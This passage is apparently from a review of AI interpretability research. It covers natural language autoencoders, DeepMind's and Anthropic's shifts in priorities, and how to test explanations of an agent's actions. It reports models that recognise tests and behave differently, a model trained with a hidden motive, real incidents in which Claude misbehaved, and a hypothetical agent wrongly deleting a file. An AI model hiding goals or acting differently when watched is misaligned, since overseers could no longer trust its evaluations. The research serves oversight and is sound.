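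Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results closer to agents' work. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the method's explanations suggested 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a set of programming problems and under 1 percent in real conversations. In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with these explanations and less than 3 percent with other tools.

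The explanations often contain false details. For example, the verbalizer may name a king who isn't mentioned in a passage about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The claims people want are about the model's reasoning, and these are harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the passage.

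Several critics trace the problem to the training goal. If the verbalizer always writes "king" for this dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to turn "king" into the right vector, so the false word scores well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such private codes consistently developed in artificial tests with known answers. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true accounts of an activity vector beat accounts of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent accounts of the same vector with one to four falsified claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Reconstruction therefore shows that an explanation belongs to a particular vector, but is much weaker evidence that each claim in it is true.

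The explanations mention testing more often for artificial scenarios than for real conversations, and less often when researchers make the scenarios more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the model's activity only reflected artificial wording. The results are good evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

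Some of these faults may be fixable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training makes explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but less accurate in their details. When they instead rewarded explanations for describing the whole range of activity that would fit them, the explanations stayed useful and false details grew more slowly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used activity from several layers and positions, reduced false claims and made the method work better on long transcripts. They also found that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

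The amount of text to generate and read is a further problem for long runs. The original method writes hundreds of tokens about each vector. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token in a 100,000-token run would take 30 million tokens. A person or another model would then have to work out which parts mattered.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on December 1, 2025 that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues say that the field's ambitious work had made disappointing progress and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning. The obstacles they list include superposition, the errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair. They add that sampling, repeated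 turns and tool calls greatly complicate the algorithm a researcher would have to explain.

Their sharpest self-criticism is that they spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity without knowing how useful the improvements were. They now prefer to test methods on tasks that resemble the real goal, starting with the simplest method. Their main example is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

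Readers who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* were divided. One worried that demanding results within ten years would discourage the open-ended curiosity behind most scientific breakthroughs. Another, who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, said the outcome was foreseeable and blamed a culture that deferred too much to Olah.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, some involving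 cyberattacks, and investigators need to know what led to each action. The team also wants to describe how models think at several levels of abstraction, which is close to what Vilas and colleagues had recommended.

Neither laboratory blames assumptions inherited from vision. DeepMind's remark about tool calls supports the view that existing methods fit agents poorly, but it applies just as well to methods from language research, such as activation patching, which also usually explains one output at a time. Anthropic's reasons mostly concern what people urgently need from interpretability. Both statements are about how to use a limited number of researchers, so they are weak evidence about whether complete explanations are possible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time.

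### Testing an explanation over a whole task

Suppose an agent writes itself a note at step 40 that old exports are safe to delete, and at step 200 it deletes a file it should have kept. An interpretability method might indicate that the agent relied on the note, that it misread a list of duplicates at step 150, or that it was trying to free up disk space regardless of what it deleted. Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers restart the run and remove the note, correct the list, or provide a larger disk.

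Because the runs vary by chance, the researchers would need many restarts. If the agent deleted the file in 60 of 100 ordinary restarts and in 20 of 100 without the note, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points. That would be strong evidence that the note mattered.

If an interpretability method traced an agent's action to a note in its transcript, someone who read the transcript might have suspected the same note, so the result alone would not be evidence for the method. The method would have to pick the right cause in advance more often than a careful reader, over many tasks. It would be most valuable where the cause isn't written down. Researchers would then change the activity that supposedly represents the agent's aim, let the agent continue with live tools, and check whether its choices changed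 as predicted a hundred steps later, including in situations the original run never reached. They would also need to make equally large changes in unrelated directions, to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the activity in general.

The CoinRun edits passed a simple version of this test in 2020. Hilton and colleagues changed one part of a network, let the agent play thousands of levels to the end, and counted the causes of its failures. The Sokoban experiments did something similar for plans. Among the language-model studies, the auditing experiment comes closest, because the auditor had to find one objective behind dozens of odd behaviors and researchers knew the right answer. But it didn't test whether anyone could predict what the model would do at each stage of a long task.
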